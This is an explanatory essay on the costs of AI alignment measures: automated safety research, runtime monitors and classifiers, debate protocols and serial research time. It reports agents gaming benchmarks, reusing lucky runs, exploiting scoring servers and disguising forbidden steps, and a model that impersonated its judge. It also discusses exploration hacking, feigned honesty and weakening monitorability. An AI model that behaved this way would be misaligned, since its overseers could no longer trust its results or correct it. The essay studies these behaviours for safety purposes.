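That condition applies to both Anthropic studies too. Chen and colleagues show how easily a search goes wrong when its score is a poor measure. When they let agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. It closed 2.0% on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse. They also ran separate searches on three jailbreak benchmarks. Each team of agents improved results on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

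Using several benchmarks solved much of this problem, but a better score still did not always mean a safer model. For deception, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the ranking. On a ten-point scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method also achieved nearly all of the top-ranked method's improvement. The audits covered four methods for each of the two failures, so the evidence is only suggestive, but much of the later search may have improved benchmark scores without making the models much safer.

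On the larger models, the main danger was excessive refusal. A model that refuses everything is safe by most measures but useless, so the researchers rejected any method that made a model refuse more harmless requests. In the search on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48 points but failed this check, and the best method that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a model that seemed to have improved more than twice as much but was less useful.

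The agents also tried to game the scoring. In the April study, some found patterns in the data that revealed correct answers without the weak teacher. Others repeated a training run with different random settings and kept the luckiest result, or used the scoring server to work out the answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

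In the August study, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score. Some agents built training data that resembled the tests or disguised a forbidden step in the description of their method. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal such plans in their written reasoning, though future models may not.

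Wen and colleagues report that they have so far spent much less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent thinking of them. They expect this to change if agents keep optimising for scores alone, because the methods may become too strange for people to follow. Both they and Anthropic argue that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations.

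### Whether anyone can score the harder problems

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that automation will carry over to the research that matters most for very capable systems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. One fuzzy task is deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's real-world behaviour. Human judgement on such questions can be wrong in consistent ways.

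Part of the difficulty is combining evidence. Suppose a developer runs ten tests for hidden aims, and each would miss a dangerous model half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which is wrong half the time, and they miss the model only when it is wrong, the chance is one in two. Somebody has to judge how much the tests have in common, because no benchmark measures that.

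Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice, and copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. In most sciences later work exposes a mistake, but in alignment the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system. Their case rests mainly on arguments about incentives and evidence, and they have not run an automated research programme and seen it fail in this way.

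Wen and colleagues suggest that developers might get around the problem if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields. Developers could then use it to train agents to judge fuzzy questions as well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that training on tasks people can check helps only if the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Confirming that it does requires the ability to judge those harder tasks, which people lack.

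There is a little direct evidence on how well current models make such judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is not far above that. A model that is very good at raising a score can apparently still be poor at judging which research is worth doing.

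In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, divides the work into experiments, conceptual research and direct work on particular AI systems. Conceptual research includes working out how to measure alignment. Anthropic's agents ran experiments and improved particular models, but humans did the conceptual work of deciding what to measure.

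Whether a fix transfers to more capable models may itself be hard to score. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) lists transfer among the problems that are hard to turn into a score for agents to improve. Chen and colleagues could measure transfer to a 14-billion-parameter model because that model already existed and was safe to test. A developer preparing a superhuman system would want to know whether a fix will hold before relying on it, and may not be able to tell whether it held even afterwards.

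For failures that people can measure, the August results are good evidence that finding a fix is now cheap enough to repeat. Scoring the fixes involves both fixed and recurring costs. The code and benchmarks, which Anthropic has released, are a fixed research cost, but benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 90%, because otherwise the agents would have little left to improve, and they note that more capable models will need newly selected tests. They also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. This selection and checking will have to be repeated for more capable models, even if the search for fixes costs almost nothing.

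Some failures may also take longer to observe. The agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each training run lasted half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took three days, an agent running the tests one at a time would finish ten in a month.

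## Monitoring that is paid for with every use of a model

Some safety measures cost money for as long as anyone uses the model, unlike tests before release, which end when the developer ships it. The main example is a monitor, a program that reads a model's inputs, outputs or reasoning while the model runs and raises an alarm or blocks the answer when something looks wrong. A monitor needs computing power for every request, so it belongs under u, the per-use overhead.

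The usual way to state this overhead is as a percentage of what the model would cost to run without the safety measure. Leike's measure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* puts lost performance in the same unit, as the extra inference compute (the computing a model uses when it answers) that would make up the loss. If the model has to write k answers instead of one on a share f of its tasks, the tax is

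u = f·(k − 1)

This gives an overhead of 100% for always taking the best of two answers, and 30% for taking the best of four on a tenth of tasks, where Leike gives 40%. It leaves out the work of picking the best answer.

A developer can therefore spend less by making each check cheaper or by running it on fewer tasks, and both approaches also work for monitors.

### Paying for reasoning that a monitor can read

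Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors that read this reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and that the monitors reading it did better still when the model reasoned for longer.

Larger models may be harder to monitor. They do more computation for each word they write, so more of their reasoning can happen inside the network, where a monitor cannot read it. OpenAI tested this by pretraining a family of models with amounts of compute that varied by a factor of 100, then training each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran the models at several levels of reasoning effort and compared those that did equally well on standard tests. A smaller model that reasoned at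 length could score as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and monitors could predict the smaller model's behaviour better.

The smaller model uses more inference compute to reach the same result, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". Suppose a large model uses 10 units of compute per word and solves a problem in 1,000 words, while a small one uses 4 units per word and needs 4,000 words. The large model uses 10,000 units and the small one 16,000, so the tax is 60%.

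OpenAI also uses the term for lost ability. The developer in the example could have used 16,000 units to let the large model reason for longer and got somewhat better answers. OpenAI calls this loss "small" but gives no general percentage, and the amount depends on which models and levels of effort a developer compares. The evidence is fairly limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and tested ability in the same fields it had used for training.

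The comparison leaves out waiting time. A model writes its reasoning one piece at a time, so a user may wait longer for the small model's 4,000 words. Running more copies of the small model does not speed up a single answer.

Research might reduce the tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a post-training method that made models' reasoning more informative to monitors on three safety benchmarks, even when nothing had previously degraded that reasoning. If this works on the largest models, a developer could keep using them and pay for some extra training on each one instead of longer reasoning on every request. But the tax can rise without any change to the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to mention incriminating information in its reasoning.

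### How Anthropic's overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1%

The clearest figures on how research lowers per-use overhead come from protection against misuse. Anthropic runs classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Preventing misuse is a different problem from making a model pursue the right goals, so these classifiers are evidence here only about the overhead of monitoring.

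Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both classifiers took 23.7% more compute than running it alone. The accompanying paper of the same name bases this estimate on the average length of 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude.ai. The percentage therefore applies to ordinary chat at the time, and could be quite different for an agent that reads a large codebase and writes a few lines.

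Much of this overhead was duplicated work, because a separate classifier has to read text that the main model has already processed. As a model processes text, it produces activations, which are lists of numbers that represent its intermediate results. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to score how harmful the text seems. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared probes with separate classifiers. A probe with an estimated overhead of about 0.1% performed about as well as a separate classifier with an overhead of 2%. A copy of the main model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, added about 4% and did slightly better than a separate classifier that added 25%. The 0.1% and 4% figures are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

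The saving also appears outside Anthropic's models. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) tested probes on another model and found that even the slowest kind of probe ran more than twice as fast as a setup with the smallest separate guard model in the comparison, which had 780 million parameters.

A probe does not have to make the final decision. It can screen all the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. The cost is then

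total = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of traffic that goes on to the second. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured four systems, with the older one set at 100:

| System | Relative compute overhead |
|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 |
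| Small classifier first, larger one for what it flags | 27.8 |
| Probe first, larger classifier for what it flags | 3.5 |

The formula accounts for the saving between the third system and the final one. In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the third system takes 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, and the first check uses more than three quarters of that. In the final system, the first check uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

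The abstract reports a 40-fold reduction in cost relative to the second system in the table, an intermediate design that cost 50% more than the older one. Compared with the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

Anthropic puts the overhead of the finished system at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, while the original 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same monitor adds a smaller percentage when the model it guards costs more to run, so the 29-fold figure is a better guide to what changed in the monitoring itself than the 24-fold drop between these percentages. Part of that change came from an updated classifier model and more efficient engineering rather than new ideas about monitoring. Those two improvements alone cut the cost of the larger classifier about threefold.

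Monitors also inconvenience users when they block harmless requests. The first version refused an extra 0.38% of such requests, and the final one refused 0.05%. Over a billion harmless requests, mistaken refusals would fall from 3.8 million to 500,000.

### When the research pays for itself

Spending F on research to lower the per-use overhead saves a developer money if

F < Q·(u₁ − u₂)

where Q is the number of uses, u₁ the old overhead and u₂ the new one. Take the hypothetical developer whose safety measures cost a fifth of a cent per request, or $10 million for 5 billion requests. A 29-fold reduction would save it about $9.7 million, so a $20 million research project would lose money. With 50 billion requests it would save about $97 million, nearly five times what the research cost. Because the method is nonrival, a second developer that reads the paper can have most of the saving without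 repeating the research.

However, probes shift some of the expense from each use of a model to the development of each new model. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so the developer has to train a new one for the next model, whereas a separate classifier reads ordinary text and can guard several models. Training a probe takes little compute, and much of the training data is reusable. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, which Claude models had written from a list of permitted and prohibited topics. Testing takes more work. People spent more than 1,700 hours testing the final 2026 system, and a developer would probably want to repeat at least part of that work for each new model.

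Reducing the compute needed for each check may not reduce the total, because developers can respond by checking more. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning, in which a model works through a written policy to judge a piece of content, took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning, it added up to 19% to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI already used small classifiers to choose which content got this compute-intensive review in areas such as biology and self-harm. It often starts a launch with strict policies and plenty of compute for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

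By September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring every external use of GPT-6 Astra that involved tools, looking for misaligned behaviour by the model itself. The *Safety overview* describes the compute required as "significant". Anthropic's 1% overhead covers a check on a narrow set of topics. Deciding whether an agent has overstepped its instructions requires much more context, so the overhead for that kind of monitoring may stay well above 1%.

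### A hundredfold cost on one action in a thousand

Even very expensive checks can be affordable if few actions need them. Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that the usual objection to costly safety measures, that cheaper rivals will undercut any firm using them, assumes the firm pays for them on every action. If only 0.1% of actions could have catastrophic consequences, and a specially vetted agent handles those at 100 times the normal cost, the overhead by the formula for Leike's measure is 0.001 × 99, or 9.9%. Gooen rounds this to 10% and concludes that research on systems with a tenfold or hundredfold safety tax might be very valuable.

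This works only if someone can identify the right 0.1% before the actions happen. The best available test is a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a user's computer. The agent used to ask permission for each risky step. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how Anthropic replaced those requests with a classifier. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check. Most other actions go through a fast yes-or-no filter, and only the actions it flags get a second check with written reasoning.

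Anthropic tried the system on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. Anthropic does not send flagged actions to an agent that costs 100 times as much, but the error rates show roughly what that would add:

| Share of actions sent to the costly agent | Overhead at 10 times the cost | Overhead at 100 times the cost |
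|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Gooen's example) | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.4% (false alarms after both checks) | 3.6% | 39.6% |
| 8.5% (false alarms from the fast filter alone) | 76.5% | 841.5% |

With the better screen, false alarms alone would quadruple Gooen's overhead figure. The fast filter would make a hundredfold treatment impractical, but a tenfold treatment would still add little overhead after both checks. These figures exclude the overhead of the screening itself.

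Most alarms are false because dangerous actions are rare. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' internal runs over five months. About 1,000 runs, at most one in 10,000, triggered a moderate alert. Many of these were deliberate tests by staff, and none outside testing triggered the most serious alert. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a screen that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions would produce about 40 false alarms for each dangerous action.

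The screen's two checks together also missed 17% of 52 real cases, collected by Anthropic, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In Gooen's scheme, those actions would go ahead without the expensive treatment. The sample is small, and the error may matter less for Gooen's purpose. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A screen that looked only for high stakes could have sent those actions for the expensive treatment, but it would also have sent many dangerous actions that users really had requested, which would raise the cost again.

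Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Human approval is also a per-use overhead because it takes the user's attention, so the automated monitor may have lowered the total overhead in this case. Business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the most active users adopted it first. Anthropic has since begun covering the cost of the classifier's extra computing for most subscribers.

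Another weakness of Gooen's calculation is that it treats all actions as equally large. The overhead depends on the share of computing that the dangerous tasks use, and one of Gooen's own examples of critical work is developing frontier language models, where a single task may run for days. If 0.1% of tasks used 2% of the computing, a hundredfold increase for those tasks would add 198% to the total instead of 10%.

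Gooen concedes that the idea fails if risk is spread across so many tasks that nobody can concentrate the protection, but doesn't expect that to happen. A developer could also rely less on prediction by giving only the expensive agent permission for the most dangerous actions. Companies similarly give bank account access to a few trusted people and make everyone else submit a request, instead of trying to guess which employee will misuse the account. Auto mode already does a simple version of this when it lets edits inside the project folder through unchecked, because a rule about folders costs almost nothing to apply. Redesigning the work around such rules is mostly a one-time cost.

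## Debate: the cost of supervising a system stronger than its judge

Monitoring and human feedback both depend on telling good behaviour from bad, which may be impossible with a superhuman system. Scalable oversight covers methods for dealing with this problem, including weak-to-strong training and debate. Researchers have worked out mathematically how some of debate's resource requirements grow as the AI system's work gets longer.

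Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program while a second system looks for flaws. The dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

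Inventing the rules of the debate is a fixed research cost. Training each new model by debate is per-model overhead, which includes paying the human judges.

### How the cost grows with the length of the work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a computation of T steps, some of which call for human judgment. Debater A writes out every step. Debater B names one step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If A is honest, B has no error to find, but if A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by redoing the computation.

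With l as the length of one question to the judge, the costs are:

- honest debater's work: O(T log T)
- judge's reading and checking: O(l log T)
- human judgments: O(1)

O notation gives the rate of growth and leaves out constant multipliers, so O(1) means the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. The honest debater can win with this number of judgments even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

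Suppose an AI system reviews the scientific literature on a question and has to decide, for each study, whether the methods are sound. A person needs half an hour to check one decision. Setting the constant multipliers to one and using logarithms to base 2, the costs are:

| Studies (T) | Person checks everything | Person judges a debate | Steps for each debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 hours | 30 minutes | about 10,000 |
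| 1,000,000 | 500,000 hours | 30 minutes | about 20 million |

The judge still has to find the disputed step, which is why the amount it reads depends on log T. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation of s elementary logical operations. This limit is 13 bits for about a thousand operations and 23 for about a million. Their model assumes all-powerful debaters, so the limit applies only to the judge's effort.

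Real judges disagree with one another, and the 2023 paper has a second protocol that allows for this. A states how likely a person is to call a given study flawed, say 75%. If B objects, several people assess the study, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. This protocol needs O(K²) human judgments, where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the judgments behind it. If K is 3, shifting every judgment's probability by one percentage point shifts the conclusion's probability by at most three points. K can grow as fast as T, and the protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

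As written, the protocol needs 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 samples of human judgment to settle an objection, or about 20 million when K is 1. The proof leaves wide margins, so a practical version might need far fewer, but even a constant number of samples can be too expensive to collect.

These results also describe a single debate, and training takes many. The human part of the per-model overhead is roughly

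v = D·h·w

where D is the number of debates in training, h the number of human judgments in each, and w the price of a judgment. At $150 an hour, a half-hour judgment costs $75. With one judgment per debate, 100,000 debates would cost $7.5 million, whether each concerns a thousand studies or a million. Ten million debates would cost $750 million. The theorem limits h but not D.

Debate would also add overhead each time the model is used. Brown-Cohen and colleagues envision running the debate without human judges once the model is in use, and trusting debater A's answer unless debater B finds a flaw. Since both debaters do about the same amount of work, including B would roughly double the computation for each answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols meant to achieve similar efficiency with only one AI system, which would remove B's computation.

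### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The 2023 protocols keep human effort low by requiring A to write out a complete argument, detailed enough that a person could in principle check all of it. For the program change, A would have to document why every piece of the code works. Recursive debate avoids this work because the debaters write down only one branch of the full argument. A splits a claim into a few subclaims, B challenges one, A splits that one again, and they continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

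A dishonest debater can exploit an opponent's limited computing power. Suppose debater A claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent, B, can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so B knows A has lied about at least one interval. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them may take more computing power than B has. B can only guess which interval to challenge, and after each guess A can split the interval again.

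This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which A has an easy strategy that B could beat only by solving an intractable problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose naturally in experiments that the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020.

In prover-estimator debate, B no longer has to locate the flaw. A, the prover, offers subclaims, and B, the estimator, gives a probability for each. A then picks a subclaim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low. A is rewarded only for getting the direction right, and the reward grows with B's error. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, B can give each a 10% chance of being false. Most of the time A will pick a true one, for which B is wrong by only ten percentage points. If A does the same thing in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so A gains almost nothing from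 making the flaw hard to find.

The guarantee for an honest prover depends on two assumptions. The first, provability, is that the AI system knows the right answers to the subclaims it uses. The second, stability, is that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. If the chance of error on each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of a wrong conclusion must be at most ρ·ε, for a modest ρ. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. In a proof with 1,000 essential steps, ρ can be 1,000.

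When stability fails, the protocol rejects the argument even if it is true. That protects the developer from false answers but makes the system less useful. A July 2026 revision of the paper repaired an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

Stability also adds to the resources training requires. If each claim splits into q subclaims and the debate goes d levels deep, B catches a lie by random challenges about once in q^d debates. With the new protocol, a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates. For eight subclaims and four levels, random challenges need 4,096 debates, while the new protocol needs about 16 if ρ is 2. The reduction depends on ρ being well below q. But the upper bound on B's computing contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about 17 million for eight. B may need much less than this bound, but for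 now the mathematics supports splitting claims into very few parts.

### Costs that return with each model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

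The argument has four parts. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means being honest in most cases, the agent stays honest during deployment, and the remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues, who wrote the sketch at the UK's AI Security Institute, do not sort the necessary work by cost, but it divides roughly as follows:

| Work | When the developer pays |
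|---|---|
| Proof that the debate game rewards honesty | Once for each protocol |
| Debate training until neither side can improve much | Each model |
| Evidence that the model did not hold back during training | Each model |
| Tests of human judges for systematic errors | Once for each kind of question |
| Tests of the AI model that imitates those judges | Each new judge model |
| Debate on every answer and action, with regular retraining | Throughout deployment |
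| Training a checker, then running several debates | Each research paper |

A model needs continued training because it may behave differently in new situations, or may only have pretended to be honest during training, so the developer never finishes paying for its alignment. The cost begins as per-model overhead and then grows with use.

The checks on each paper could also waste good work, because the agent's paper counts as safe to use only if it passes all n debates. If a single debate wrongly rejects 5% of sound papers, ten independent debates would reject about 40% of them.

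The item about holding back concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For instance, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for ruling this out but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. Developers would therefore have to pay for more fixed research before anyone could estimate this part of the per-model overhead.

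The sketch covers only a slightly superhuman system in a setting where serious harm would take many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues don't expect that condition to hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, where one mistake could be catastrophic and retraining afterwards would not help. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for paying too little attention to risks over a system's whole life, which safety-critical industries do consider. If that criticism is right, developers should also budget for keeping the safety case up to date.

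### Experiments with weaker judges

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it supervises. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to maintain oversight and the other tries to defeat it. They rated the models' general ability in Elo points, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if developers could bridge it with a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one.

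| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the secret killer in a group) | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

A judge who tosses a coin succeeds 50% of the time in Debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with theirs. The estimated success rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger.

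A more hopeful result was that, on three of four question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not become much harder to judge. Engels and colleagues also found that the best number of links in the chain rises with the gap in every game except the one about backdoors, so a wider gap would mean more intermediate models, each with its own alignment cost. Every link has to hold, and if five links each hold 90% of the time, all five hold at once only 59% of the time.

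That study prompted existing models without training any. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini family to solve mathematics problems, using as the judge a weaker Gemini model that never saw the correct answers. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy later fell.

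Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% in a run that used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two runs. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy doesn't collapse is more useful than the two-point gain suggests.

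Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Kenton and colleagues don't give the total extra compute. They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Adding a rebuttal by the solver then nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge, so a developer can partly make up for a weaker judge with longer debates. But the gap between judge and solver was small in this experiment. The normal judge could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself, while a person supervising a superhuman system might be able to solve none.

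In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, which persuaded the judge. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the players, debate training will probably teach them to fool the judge.

Whether debate helps depends on the models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles. On a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. This rule is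 tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but it suggests that developers would have to check both conditions for each new combination of model and judge. Rebuttals added nothing measurable, so without further training a single critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost.

Replacing human judges with AI models would make w much smaller, but it may remove the benefit of debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Among the human judges, groups using weighted votes did best, at 65.3%, but a developer would have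 to pay every member of the group.

### Whether training finds the honest strategy

The theorems establish that an honest debater has a winning strategy and enough compute to use it, but not that training will produce such a debater. In the prover-estimator paper, the proof that a good estimator exists constructs one using a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training could find the right strategies in a reasonable time. Their evidence is that efficient methods exist for games small enough to list every strategy in a table, and a debate between neural networks is too large for that.

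One of Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggests that the search may be hard. They trained the critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was its task, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

The theory also holds only if the judge's errors are mostly random. Asking more people reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that such systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Using a more varied group of judges might help, but it would raise the cost per debate.

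If the assumptions hold, longer and more complex work need not require more human judgments per debate, which is a strong result about h. It does not settle D or the cost of showing that a model has not held back. A developer could spend its whole budget on debates and still not know whether it had trained an honest system or one that had learned what its judges believe.

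## Research that needs consecutive time: the models of Soares and Trammell

Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, so a developer who wants to rely on debate has to wait for more research. How long that takes depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, published a toy model of this problem in which humans do the alignment research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, models research of any kind after AI systems have taken it over.

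### Soares's 25 years

Soares thinks most projects that advance both AI capabilities and alignment do more harm than good, because they usually advance the kind of alignment work that extra people could do anyway. He was answering a common defence of such projects, in which a researcher admits that the work will bring powerful AI closer but argues that it helps alignment even more and is therefore good on balance.

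In the toy model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares finds it more realistic that 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years divide into four parts that each take 25 consecutive years. Four people can work on these at the same time, but nobody can finish any part sooner.

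Suppose AGI is 26 years away and work on all four long parts starts now, so that they will be ready with a year to spare. A research programme could complete all 900 divisible person-years but bring AGI forward by two years. Soares calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence". When AGI arrives after 24 years, each of the long parts is still a year short, so researchers can't align the system even though they have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years, or 99.6%.

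The same numbers show how soon extra staff stop helping:

| Researchers | Time to finish all the work |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years |
| 20 | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years |
| 4,000 | 25 years |

Forty people are enough because four can take the long serial parts while the other 36 complete five short pieces each. The serial parts are only 10% of the person-years, but with 40 or more researchers they determine when the work finishes.

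Soares invented these figures for illustration, so they are not evidence of how long alignment will take. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that some essential part of the research takes many consecutive years, and that AGI may come before those years have passed.

### Which alignment research is serial

Soares's clearest example of divisible work is "AI psychologizing", the study of how a particular artificial mind thinks. If researchers had good enough tools for looking inside a model, many people could each examine a piece of it and pool their findings. His clearest example of serial work is theory, such as understanding what minds and optimisation are, or finding the right concepts for thinking about them. Soares places much current alignment research somewhere between the two. As a rule of thumb, work that stays close to observing a system's behaviour is easier to divide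 than work that depends on a good conceptual framework.

By that rule, most of the work on InstructGPT was divisible, since contractors could rank answers at the same time. The search for fixes by Anthropic's agents was divisible too. The mathematics of debate looks more serial. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, and a protocol designed to address it appeared in 2025. Nobody could have started on a fix before someone noticed the problem. The steps didn't necessarily have to take seven years, though, because more people might have completed them faster.

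The argument for long stretches of serial work relies mostly on examples from the history of science. Soares doubts that anyone could produce something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for several years to rework the basic concepts. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915.

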